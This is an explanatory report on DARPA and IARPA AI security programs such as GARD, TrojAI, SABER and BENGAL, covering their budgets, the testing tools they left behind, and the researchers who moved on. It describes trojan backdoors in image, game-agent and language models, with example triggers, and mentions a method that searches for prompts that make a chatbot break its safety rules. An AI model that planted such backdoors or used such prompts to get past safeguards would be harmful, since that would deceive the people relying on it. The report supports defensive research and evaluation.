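Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028. If the program started with that contract and keeps to the 24-month schedule in the call for proposals, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026, held its first three experiments in June, August and November, and will end in February 2027. The drone exercise would then run from March to November 2027.

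DARPA had published no results from SABER by late 2026, and it may never release the most important ones. The program is good evidence that the agency still takes attacks on perception seriously, but it has not yet added to the public evidence on whether those attacks work in battle.

### A different kind of guarantee

GARD's theorists never produced the performance guarantees that DARPA wanted, and the agency isn't seeking them in SABER. DARPA told bidders that "provable guarantees may be less important" than attacks that work in the field.

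Another DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), also seeks guarantees, but for a different purpose. It aims to predict mathematically what a generative model can and can't do. DARPA opened it to proposals in June 2024 with *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024).

A buyer may learn little from a test score about how a model will answer other questions. DARPA (2024) explained in announcing the program that a chatbot can give a completely different answer when someone slightly rewords a question or changes its word order. Program manager Patrick Shafto argued that only mathematics could guarantee how a model's performance would carry over from a test to real use.

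AIQ's theory teams work on three levels. On the first, they use a model's results on some questions to predict its score on others that the testers hold back. The prediction must be within 5% of the actual score, which means between 76% and 84% if the model gets 80% of the new questions right. The second level covers whole classes of problems that depend on shared skills. On the third, the teams try to work out which model design suits a class of problems, such as whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's smaller phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

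Separate teams check the predictions. One of them, Kitware, received $3.7 million to build testing software, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). SRI, which had built detectors for TrojAI, won an AIQ contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). AIQ's testers can choose models that classify or generate images, as well as language models.

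Even a perfect AIQ prediction would not guarantee a limit on the damage an attacker could do, which is what GARD's theorists wanted. Suppose the theory correctly predicts that a model will recognize 99% of the stop signs it encounters. That helps a buyer who expects ordinary streets, but an attacker can look for the other 1% or make a sticker that causes a new failure. AIQ's call cites attacks that extract training data from a model as a sign that the theory is inadequate, but the program judges its teams on how accurately they predict a model's performance, not on how well the model resists attack.

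## Was image-robustness money moved to language models?

There is no good evidence that DARPA cut GARD to pay for research on language models. GARD ended roughly on schedule, and other AI security programs started around the same time. The clearest shift from images to language models happened inside TrojAI, where IARPA kept the program and gave its teams new models to test.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "redirected", which can mean that a funder cut one program to pay for another, let a program expire and then started a different one, or hired the same researchers to study something new. Only a cut takes money from work that would otherwise have continued.

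### How to read a justification book

Each year the Pentagon defends its budget request to Congress in volumes called justification books. A fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2024 began in October 2023.

The budget books sort research by type, such as basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2020) explains. Each type contains budget lines called program elements, which split into projects and then into named programs. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), part of the book for fiscal 2020, lists $442.6 million for the program element of the same name. Of that, $161.2 million is for its artificial intelligence project, which includes $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, a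 program on the safety of autonomous machines that learn.

Each program is listed with an amount for the fiscal year that had ended, an amount for the year then under way, and a request for the next. For Assured Autonomy, these were $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.5 million for fiscal 2019, and $25.6 million for fiscal 2020.

The book also gives a short reason for each change. "Program completion" means the work is over, but a program's funding can also drop to zero because DARPA has moved it to another budget line. In DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018), funding for a computer chip program called HIVE falls from $19.9 million to zero in one year, and the stated reason is that the program moved.

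A budget request can differ a lot from what the agency gets. In early 2018, DARPA expected to need $376.9 million for this program element in fiscal 2020. A year later it requested $442.6 million because it wanted to start new AI programs. It received $416.9 million, according to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*. The gap between the request and the final amount was about two and a half times GARD's request for fiscal 2024, so nobody could trace GARD's money through totals like these.

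Congress causes some of the changes. For fiscal 2019, it added $25 million for AI to this program element and cut $15.4 million through general reductions. Others are routine, such as the $13.2 million that went to small-business research programs in fiscal 2018.

Even the final figure, which the books call "actual", is roughly what the agency had available to commit to contracts, not cash paid out. Contractors may do the work and bill for it later. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a summary table published under the Pentagon's new name, has separate columns for the actual amounts in fiscal 2025, the amounts Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, and the department's plan for spending them.

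### The figures by year

In this table, a question mark means that a program was active but its yearly budget is missing. It doesn't mean zero.

| Fiscal year | GARD | AI Cyber Challenge | AI Quantified | SABER | Related programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Call for proposals | – | – | – | Adversarial AI for RF: $9.0 million requested; Assured Autonomy: $17.5 million |
| 2020 | ? (work begins) | – | – | – | Assured Autonomy: $25.6 million requested |
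| 2021–2022 | ? | – | – | – | ? |
| 2023 | ? | ? (contest begins) | – | – | ? |
| 2024 | $10 million requested | ? ($14 million in semifinal prizes) | ? (call for proposals) | – | ? |
| 2025 | Nothing requested | ? ($8.5 million in final prizes) | ? (contracts begin) | ? (call for proposals) | ? |
| 2026 | – | – | ? | ? (four known contracts, about $13 million in total) | AI Forge: ? |
| 2027 | – | – | ? | ? | AI Forge: ? |

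The gaps are too large to calculate the total cost of any of these programs. Multiplying GARD's $10 million by its four years would probably give too low a figure, because DARPA planned to wind the program down and hand over its results in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop. DARPA programs often shrink toward the end. For example, funding for LORELEI, a translation program for less common languages, fell from $19.2 million to $9.1 million, and then to a request of $4.0 million, as its development work finished.

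GARD was also a very small part of DARPA's budget. Its last request was less than a quarter of 1% of the $4.4 billion the agency had for research and development in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*.

DARPA may be funding the newer programs from a different budget line than GARD's. It classed GARD as basic research, so GARD's early funding probably came from the program element described in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019). That element includes a mathematics and computer science project, for which DARPA requested $220.8 million for fiscal 2020. HigherGov's summary of the applied research budget line lists automated bug-finding, measuring generative AI, and making battlefield AI robust under a single project. The summary doesn't name the programs, but its descriptions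 match the AI Cyber Challenge, AI Quantified (AIQ) and SABER.

If both guesses are right, paying for the new programs with GARD's money would have meant moving it between program elements. The Pentagon has to follow congressional guidance on such moves, called "reprogrammings", and the justification books have a row for them. But DARPA could have avoided a reprogramming by requesting less money for basic research one year and more for applied research the next.

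### A program that vanished

One earlier case, Adversarial AI for RF (radio frequency), looks more like a cut. In February 2018 DARPA requested $9.0 million to start the program, which would protect military AI, particularly in electronic warfare, from enemies trying to make it give wrong answers. Its purpose was close to GARD's, but it covered radio signals instead of images.

A year later, the program was no longer listed under its project, even in the column for fiscal 2019. For that year, the project's two remaining large programs had together gained $5.3 million and the project's total had fallen by $3.7 million, amounts that add up to exactly $9.0 million.

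The 2019 book doesn't mention the program. DARPA may have dropped it and given more than half of its money to the other two, or it may have moved the program to another line or renamed it, in which case the other two grew for their own reasons. Matching sums alone can't establish a transfer, and there is no matching sum for GARD.

### A break in fiscal 2026

Extending the comparison into fiscal 2026 raises another problem. DARPA's Information & Communications Technology line, previously $364.8 million, and its basic research line both fall to zero that year, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*. Yet DARPA's total request was about 10% more than it had received the year before.

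DARPA rearranged its budget for fiscal 2026, so a program missing from its old line that year may still be running. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists two projects, worth $445.3 million and $974.0 million, that officially start in fiscal 2026 with no earlier funding, but both consolidate work that DARPA used to list elsewhere.

GARD's zero is more trustworthy. It came a year before the rearrangement, and the justification books explained that the effort was wrapping up.

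### The $310 million for AI Forward

The fiscal 2025 budget request included no money for GARD but an additional $310 million for AI Forward, DARPA's initiative on trustworthy AI. Together, the two figures can give the impression that DARPA had replaced a small program on image attacks with a huge one on newer AI.

AI Forward isn't comparable to the image-robustness programs, because it covers much more than security. The White House described its goal as technology that "operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people", and meets national security and social needs. A program could serve that goal without studying attacks. Its predecessor, AI Next, had cost DARPA more than $2 billion since 2018, and about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way.

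GARD's last request was only 3% of the $310 million. Congress funded the Pentagon for fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing act and listed its own changes to individual projects in *Project Level Adjustment Tables to Accompany Division A, Title IV* (2025). The $310 million was only a White House request, so it doesn't show how much AI Forward received.

### Which meaning fits which program?

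| Programs compared | Was one cut to pay for the other? | Did a new program follow an expired one? | Did the same organizations take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD and the AI Cyber Challenge | No evidence | Partly; the contest began before GARD ended | Georgia Tech |
| GARD and AIQ | No evidence | Yes; the call came out in GARD's last funded year | Not established |
| GARD and SABER | No evidence | Yes, about a year later | Not established |
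| TrojAI and BENGAL | Unknown; budgets not public | Partly; IARPA planned BENGAL while TrojAI was running | Carnegie Mellon |
| TrojAI's image and language-model rounds | No; both belonged to one program | No | Yes |

The best argument that GARD wasn't cut is its schedule. DARPA set the planned end date almost four years before ChatGPT came out, so that date can't have been a reaction to chatbots.

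DARPA could have extended GARD, though, as IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022. DARPA's managers may have decided that a few more years of work on image attacks would be worth less than something new. That would be a change in priorities, but a budget justification book wouldn't necessarily show it, because a program that nobody renewed looks the same there as one that finished its work.

There is better evidence that newer programs succeeded GARD. DARPA's Information Innovation Office issued the calls for both GARD and AIQ, and it also funds SABER. The agency's research budget fell by about 5.5% in fiscal 2025, to a preliminary $4.1 billion, so its offices presumably relied on expiring programs to free money for new ones. GARD's end would have freed a little, as would the end of every other program that finished around then.

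But little of this money went to research on the weaknesses of language models. SABER doesn't target language models, the AI Cyber Challenge only used them as tools, and AIQ studies their performance more than their resistance to attack. Of the programs in the table, only BENGAL and the last rounds of TrojAI, both funded by IARPA, were mainly about these weaknesses.

Some organizations moved from the older programs to the newer ones. SRI went from TrojAI to AIQ, and IBM from GARD to BENGAL. But these are large institutions, so the name on a contract doesn't show whether the same researchers are doing the work. Georgia Tech's object-detection work for GARD, for example, needed quite different skills from those needed for the AI Cyber Challenge. A proper count of the organizations that moved would also have to include subcontractors.

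TrojAI's teams are a much clearer case. Groups such as Purdue's moved from images to language models while working on the same problem for the same agency, which did not have to end an image program first.

### What can't be counted

Most of the information needed for IARPA's side of the comparison isn't public. IARPA is funded through the national intelligence budget, and the government publishes that budget's total but doesn't itemize IARPA's programs.

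The testing costs that former IARPA director Jason Matheny gave imply that a typical unclassified program costs about $10 million a year in total. BENGAL's limit of $4 million per team works out to no more than $10 million a year for its five lead organizations. These figures give a rough sense of scale, but they are not evidence that $10 million moved from TrojAI to BENGAL, because the first is a rule of thumb for typical programs and the second is a ceiling.

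One of the two big DARPA projects created in fiscal 2026 also includes classified programs that the public budget books don't describe, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*.

The AI Cyber Challenge is hard to count for a different reason. Unlike a research contract, which pays for planned work, a prize rewards a result, and the winners can spend it as they like. The teams may have spent more or less than they won. The prize total also doesn't measure DARPA's spending, because DARPA shared the contest with ARPA-H. The credits that AI companies donated weren't public money, so they don't belong in the comparison.

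SABER's contracts are easier to compare with GARD, but only roughly. Spread over two years, the four known contracts would come to $6–7 million a year, somewhat less than GARD's last budget request. That leaves out other costs, such as the toolkit and the exercises, so SABER's full budget may well be larger than GARD's was at the end. Most of that money will go to attacks on computer vision systems, the subject DARPA had supposedly abandoned.

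## Which tools, test methods and data outlived the two programs?

The Pentagon's toolkit for testing AI still includes GARD's main software, though it deals mostly with image models. TrojAI left a large public collection of models, but fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped, and no agency appears to have taken over its leaderboard for trojan detectors.

### Armory's second version

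The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a program at the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) that gathers software for testing AI models and makes it easier to use. Two Six Technologies began adapting Armory for JATIC in 2023, while GARD was still running, so the handover that DARPA described in March 2024 was already well under way.

Two Six Technologies started its new version of Armory from an exact copy of GARD's and expected to change it radically, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*. It first kept the copy on a closed server because the CDAO hadn't decided how to handle open-source software. By December 2023 it was releasing the new version publicly as armory-library.

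GARD's Armory ran a whole experiment from a configuration file. Its successor, Armory-library, is a small set of functions that engineers add to their own programs (Two Six Technologies, 2023). It still uses ART for its evaluations. The new design suits offices that already have testing software, but it leaves more decisions about a test to the user.

Few people outside the military seem to use the new Armory. Two Six promised JATIC a new version every quarter, but at the end of August 2025 the latest publicly recorded release was 14 months old. Engineers had changed the code as recently as that July, though only three people had contributed in the previous year. The package had 61 downloads in a month. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 18 people had starred (bookmarked) it, compared with 183 for GARD's version, according to Ecosyste.ms. These figures may miss many military users, who can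 get the tools from JATIC's own server.

ART has a much larger following, with about 6,000 stars and 67 releases, according to Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Some of the work for JATIC also improved the public version. *ART 1.16.0* lists two changes with a JATIC label. One makes the software report an error if a user sets an option that doesn't exist. Without that error, a tester who mistypes a setting could run a weaker attack than intended and conclude that a model is robust.

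The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is still mainly a tool for the kinds of model GARD studied. Its documentation says it supports all data types, and gives images, tables, audio and video as examples. Version 1.20.0, from mid-2025, added support for recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. The release also added a score that uses generative AI to measure a model's robustness. Neither addition tests a language model. Development may also be slowing. ART has averaged a release about every five weeks, but in June 2026 the newest was still 1.20.1, a minor update to 1.20.0.

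### A simpler toolkit for military testers

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from February 2024, lists ART and Armory among 11 JATIC tools. Most of the others look for ordinary faults. For example, one simulates the effects of a real sensor on an image, and another finds images that are probably mislabeled. JATIC initially focused on image classification and object detection, which had also dominated GARD. CDAO still recommended JATIC to Pentagon staff in 2026, in *Testing and Evaluation*.

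IBM also built a simpler version of ART for JATIC. *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* describes a selection of ART's attacks, with guides, standard measures and an interface for people who do little programming. HEART follows the same technical rules as JATIC's other tools, so testers can use it on the same models and data. They can choose an attack by whether it would work as a physical object, how it changes the input, and whether the attacker can see inside the model. IBM designed HEART with drones and surveillance in mind, according to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. The package listing *heart-library* shows that HEART had reached version 0.5.0 by September 2025.

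HEART addresses the CDAO's finding that many of the Pentagon's AI testers lacked experience. The CDAO wanted people without AI expertise to be able to do 80% to 90% of the job. But GARD had shown how much a test depends on the expertise of the person running it. In remarks DARPA published when it released the software, Draper said that trust often comes from testing by "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data".

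A standard attack chosen from a menu is a fair test of a model with no defense. But if a vendor adds JPEG compression, which looked much stronger in GARD's easier tests than it was, the tester has to know how to adapt the attack. HEART contains the parts for a stronger test, but its users have to recognize when they need one.

### Separate tests for language models

The CDAO turned to other suppliers for ways to test language models. In the same month as the slides, it gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company, a one-year contract to develop methods of testing the models for military use, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Scale AI was to measure the models' performance and write test questions based on military work, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports.

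The CDAO's red-teaming pilot on military medicine used people instead of attack software, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped recruit them. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models. Clinicians are more likely than ART to notice dangerous medical advice, but they can't try thousands of variations on a prompt.

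In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and ODNI, IARPA's parent, asked companies for something closer to a general-purpose Armory. For this project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, they wanted an "evaluation harness", software that can run any AI system through the government's own tests, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026). The harness has to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, simulate a failing network, and launch attacks automatically, including hostile prompts.

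Like GARD, the request calls for reproducible results. It also calls for tests that vendors can't easily game, which was one purpose of TrojAI's hidden models. DefenseScoop's account doesn't mention Armory or NIST's software, although the government had paid for both. A bidder could reuse either, but Armory would need new attacks for language models, and NIST's software was designed to run trojan detectors.

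### What others did with TrojAI's models

Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's last program manager, said the program's data had become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, he gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center that had no part in TrojAI. Its researchers presented work on trojans at the Black Hat security conference, and Reese said they had relied on TrojAI data to build a kind of firewall.

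The institute's published research shows a looser connection. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used a version of the lava game that APL researchers had developed, but trained their own agents. They were interested in triggers that look like a normal part of the game. An earlier defense cleans each picture by removing anything that doesn't resemble ordinary play. In the video game Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick.

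They then trained one clean agent and one trojaned agent to cross the lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares. Without it, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 games. The researchers recorded the activity of 256 units inside the trojaned agent, which differed between games with the goal in view and games with the cross in view. They then trained simple classifiers on clean games only, to flag unusual activity. The classifiers detected up to 92% of the games that contained a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others.

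This is useful because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or collect any trojaned models, as most TrojAI detectors required. But the experiment covered only one small game. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to a person after an alarm. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it would do so on 30 of every 1,000 ordinary trips. Their 2024 Black Hat talk, *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also included a simulated fusion reactor, which wasn't among TrojAI's tests. The talk may have used other TrojAI material, but the paper is evidence that the program's test designs were useful to outsiders, not that its models were.

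The test team kept adding to this material after the research teams finished in December 2024. In May 2025, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues published four game environments with triggers that can occur in normal play (*Backdoors in DRL*).

That same month, NIST released the models it had trained for TrojAI but left out of the published rounds. It warned that they "should not be considered high quality", because some were inaccurate and others had triggers that often failed. Those faults make the collection useful to outside researchers, who can now repeat SEI's tests of detectors on models with less reliable triggers.

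The published language models are more limited. In one, a phrase about ice in a glacier cave makes the model write about a suburb of Detroit. Bhasin and colleagues designed their search method for fixed responses like this one, and wrote that it would need significant changes for models whose trojan switches off safety training. They tested only its last step on such models.

### Detectors without a known user

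TrojAI's teams and testers produced more than 150 publications, according to SIGNAL Media. That is a lot for a program of its size, but the count covers the program's own work, not its use by others. Outsiders could download the models and submit detectors to the leaderboard, yet Reese and colleagues admitted that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved".

NIST wanted each submission to be useful after its round ended, so to get an official score, a team's detector had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of models as well as judge a single one. Detectors still need retuning for each new type of model, but this requirement makes that easier. A buyer would need suitable example models for the retuning, and TrojAI's public ones are mostly image classifiers and small text models. Its Llama 2 models would be a poor guide to a system released in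 2026.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped for commercial antivirus software for AI models and thought some of the research teams might start companies. He didn't name a product or an agency that was using the detectors. GARD's software does have a named recipient, the CDAO, but public records contain little about what the CDAO has found with it.

### Which test practices survived?

The table follows four practices into the programs that came afterward. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions don't settle the question.

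| Program | Separate test team | Hidden test data | Public release | Attacks adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Yes | Mostly public data | Software, photographs and teaching material | Yes |
| TrojAI | Yes | Yes | Models, with the answers | Partly |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Yes | All seven finalists' systems | No |
| BENGAL | Yes, to check each team's own results | No common set | Unclear | Up to each team |
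| AI Quantified | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| SABER | Red team separate from the vehicle teams | Not applicable | Restricted | Yes |

Using separate testers is the most durable of these practices, probably because it is useful whatever the subject. But while NIST decided what TrojAI's teams had to detect, BENGAL's testers check claims that the teams defined themselves.

DARPA could publish GARD's attacks because most of them were already known. SABER's findings may be harder to release because they could include new ways to stop military vehicles.

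Adaptive attacks have carried over least well, considering how clearly GARD showed their importance. TrojAI's testers made some rounds harder after seeing what detectors could do, but they didn't design a new trojan to beat each detector, which would have been expensive because every test requires newly trained models. SABER's red team can study the same kind of machine over several months. AI Forge's planners wanted common measures of performance under adaptive attack, but those were still a research goal in 2026.

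Hidden test data has spread beyond security. In its slides, the CDAO warns testers that they will "almost certainly get it wrong" when they first divide data between training and testing, and advises them to save some data for later. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. It began with three tests and one model, and NIST (2026) hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

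### No replacement for the leaderboard

AITE resembles TrojAI's testing system, but it measures how well the models that developers submit perform on test data from outside organizations. A trojaned model would probably do well, because an ordinary set of test questions is unlikely to contain its trigger.

Other researchers have run trojan contests for limited periods. In one, entrants had to reconstruct the triggers in an image classifier well enough for people to recognize them. SEI entered a method called FEUD, which describes a rough reconstruction in words and then uses an image generator to draw it more clearly. The organizers showed the results to 100 people, who chose from eight possible triggers, and 92% recognized a clownfish but only 3% recognized an apple. FEUD had the second-highest average in the contest. The contest tested whether a warning would help a person find out what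 is wrong, which TrojAI's detection scores didn't measure.

BackdoorLLM is a public benchmark that Reese and colleagues describe as one of the first for trojans in language models. It gives researchers standard software for planting trojans in several model families and testing the results. This makes studies easier to compare, but researchers run the tests themselves, so it can't replace a neutral tester that keeps its test models hidden.

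A permanent leaderboard would need someone to keep training trojaned models as the technology changed. For its first round with language models, NIST used only a small share of the models it trained, and today's models are larger. Reese suggested an organization could act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI, like the American company that tests the safety of electrical goods. It could charge vendors for inspections, and the fees might pay for new test models, but nobody appears to have started one for trojans.

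### Where the researchers went

Purdue's team is the clearest case of image-era expertise moving to language models. In their 2023 *BENGAL Proposers' Day Presentation*, Tan and Zhang cited their group's top results in TrojAI to attract partners for BENGAL. They said that PICCOLO, which they had developed to find triggers in text classifiers, was also their main technique for a public contest on language models and for finding weaknesses in ChatGPT. PICCOLO could search for a prompt that made a chatbot break its safety rules much as it searched for a trojan's trigger. The group also reported 20 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins, add-ons that connect the chatbot to other software.

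Researchers at Purdue and Peraton turned to language models within TrojAI. Purdue's researchers developed BAIT there, and Peraton's were still publishing on trojans in language models in January 2025. IARPA doesn't list Purdue among the five organizations leading BENGAL teams, though it could be a subcontractor.

The engineers who built GARD's test software mostly stayed with images. Two Six and IBM both later worked on JATIC, and at least one of Armory's main developers under GARD was still contributing to its new version in 2025. IBM also leads a BENGAL team, but the people who maintain ART may not be involved. The same doubt applies to Carnegie Mellon, whose TrojAI work came from SEI, a federally funded center within the university with its own staff.
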